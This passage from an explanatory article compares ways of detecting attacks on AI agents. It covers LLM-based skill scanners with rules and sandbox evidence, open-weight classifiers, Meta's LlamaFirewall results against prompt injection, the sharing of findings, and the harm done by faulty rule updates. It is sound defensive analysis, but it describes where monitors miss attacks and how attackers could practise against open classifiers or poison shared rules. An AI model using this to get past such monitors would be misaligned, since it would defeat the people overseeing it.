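| The skill alone | 54 | 21 |
| The skill and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| The skill and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| The skill, rule matches and sandbox records | 68 | 5 |

When the models had no sandbox records, rule matches made them much less likely to flag a skill. False alarms fell from 21 to 3, but the system caught barely half as many malicious skills. The paper doesn't establish why, but the models may have treated the absence of a serious match as a sign that a skill was safe.

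With the sandbox records, the system caught five more malicious skills when it used the rules. It still caught every one it had caught without them, and it raised no new false alarms. If the rules had made no difference, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers also ran each skill in the sandbox only once, and another run might have produced different evidence.

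Rule matches alone did not reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. Harmless skills triggered an average of 106 YARA matches, and malicious ones triggered 60. A scanner that counted YARA matches caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, which combines rules with code analysis, also caught 73 malicious skills but flagged 33 harmless ones. With its optional language model switched on, it caught 68 and wrongly flagged 40. Adding a model to a set of rules doesn't necessarily make it more precise, although this model had only 8 billion parameters, compared with 122 billion for the one in the paper's own system.

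The full system's precision of 93% depends on a test in which more than half the skills were malicious. In ATR's scan of real skills, the project confirmed only about 0.8% as malware. If that were the true rate, the system's 85% recall and 8% false positive rate would give a precision of about 7%. It would still be useful for choosing which skills a person should examine, but an operator couldn't block everything it flagged.

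The system is also slow. The language models alone typically took nearly two minutes, which is acceptable before installing a skill but not before every tool call. The researchers didn't test the system against attackers who knew how it worked.

### Open-weight classifiers

A trained model can be as public as a Sigma rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, follows a policy that the operator writes. An organisation that runs the model can keep the same version for as long as it likes and test it without sending anything to OpenAI. The organisation can also share its policy, which others can read and improve as they would a public rule.

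Such a policy is easier to move between products than a Sigma rule because it doesn't depend on field names. But two models, or two versions of the same model, may apply a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently. Organisations that share a policy should therefore also share test cases and name the model they used. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples for one purpose can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also needs a lot of computing power. Attackers can also download gpt-oss-safeguard, although they might not have an operator's private policy.

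Meta's LlamaFirewall, released in 2025, combines open models with written rules. A small classifier called PromptGuard 2 scans text for attempts to hijack an agent. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. CodeShield uses written patterns to find security flaws in code the agent produces.

Meta tested the two models on AgentDojo, a suite of prompt injection tests. Without protection, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 reduced this to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. If their misses had been independent, the combination would have let through about 1.2% (17.6% × 0.43 × 0.16). The difference is small and could be chance, but it's also what one would expect if attacks that get past one model are more likely to get past the other.

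The combination clearly improved security, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, mostly because of AlignmentCheck. Since both models are open, an attacker can practise against the whole combination in private, which isn't possible when one layer is a closed classifier.

### Exchanging findings

Organisations can share what they have detected without sharing the detector. If a company attaches an ATR label to an incident in MISP, others can see what kind of attack it was, even if a closed classifier caught it. The company can also limit who receives the information. This fits Swire's argument that defenders should share information widely when it helps them a lot, while also considering how much it helps attackers. Sharing could be particularly valuable if AI vendors' findings overlap as little as the threat feeds that Bouwman and colleagues compared.

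Common labels help only if people apply them consistently, and security products already give the same threats different ATT&CK labels. Scores are even harder to exchange, because 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. A useful detection report would include the evidence as well as the verdict.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a system that reports its findings in SARIF, a standard format for the results of code-scanning tools. Each finding includes the file, the line numbers and the suspicious text. When the system wrongly classified a research tool as malware, its report described the tool's installation command as a harmless setup step in one finding and as a remote attack in another. Someone who received only the verdict could not have noticed the contradiction.

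Evidence from agents is often private. A tool call may contain a customer's data or a working password, so a company may have to remove details that another organisation would need to check the finding.

### When an update goes wrong

The more organisations reuse a rule, the more damage a faulty version can do. Microsoft gives the example of a typo in a policy file that disables every rule for denying actions, leaving an agent unprotected until somebody notices. An attacker could cause a similar failure by getting a harmful change, such as an exclusion for the attacker's own software, accepted into a shared collection. A reviewer might spot the change because public rules are readable. But a small project such as ATR has few people to review changes, and users who copy updates automatically may not review them at all.

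A bad rule can also stop systems from working. In July 2019, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, released a new firewall rule to all its servers at once. The rule contained a regular expression that used up the servers' processing capacity, and websites that relied on Cloudflare were unavailable for about 27 minutes. This happened even though the rule was in a trial mode that wasn't supposed to block anything. ATR's rules also consist largely of regular expressions, and they run on text that attackers may have written.

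The most damaging case involved a closed product, CrowdStrike's Falcon security software. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection content, roughly the equivalent of a closed rule, to Windows machines running Falcon. The content used 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it crashed the whole machine because it ran in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the content because of a fault in the tool. The company withdrew the content after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many of them had to be repaired by hand.

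Customers could postpone new versions of the Falcon program, but not updates to this kind of content. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more choice about when to receive them. If it had sent the faulty content to 1% of those machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Vendors present the ability to update every customer at once as an advantage of closed classifiers, but it is also why this failure was so large.

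Layering protects against some of these failures, depending on how the layers are combined. In the earlier example, if the detector with 60% recall silently stopped working, a monitor that alerts when either detector fires would still catch 50% of attacks, while one that requires both to fire would catch none. If that detector instead began to flag everything, the first monitor would flag everything too, while the second would alert whenever the other detector did.

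Microsoft's refusal to build ATR into its core program is a reasonable precaution against faults in a project it doesn't control. Operators can take similar precautions by keeping a known version of the rules, testing each update on their own logs and releasing it to a few machines first. These steps delay new rules, which may cover an attack that is already spreading. Operators can avoid much of that risk by letting new rules raise alerts immediately on a separate system, where a faulty rule can't stop the agents, and allowing them to block actions only after a trial.
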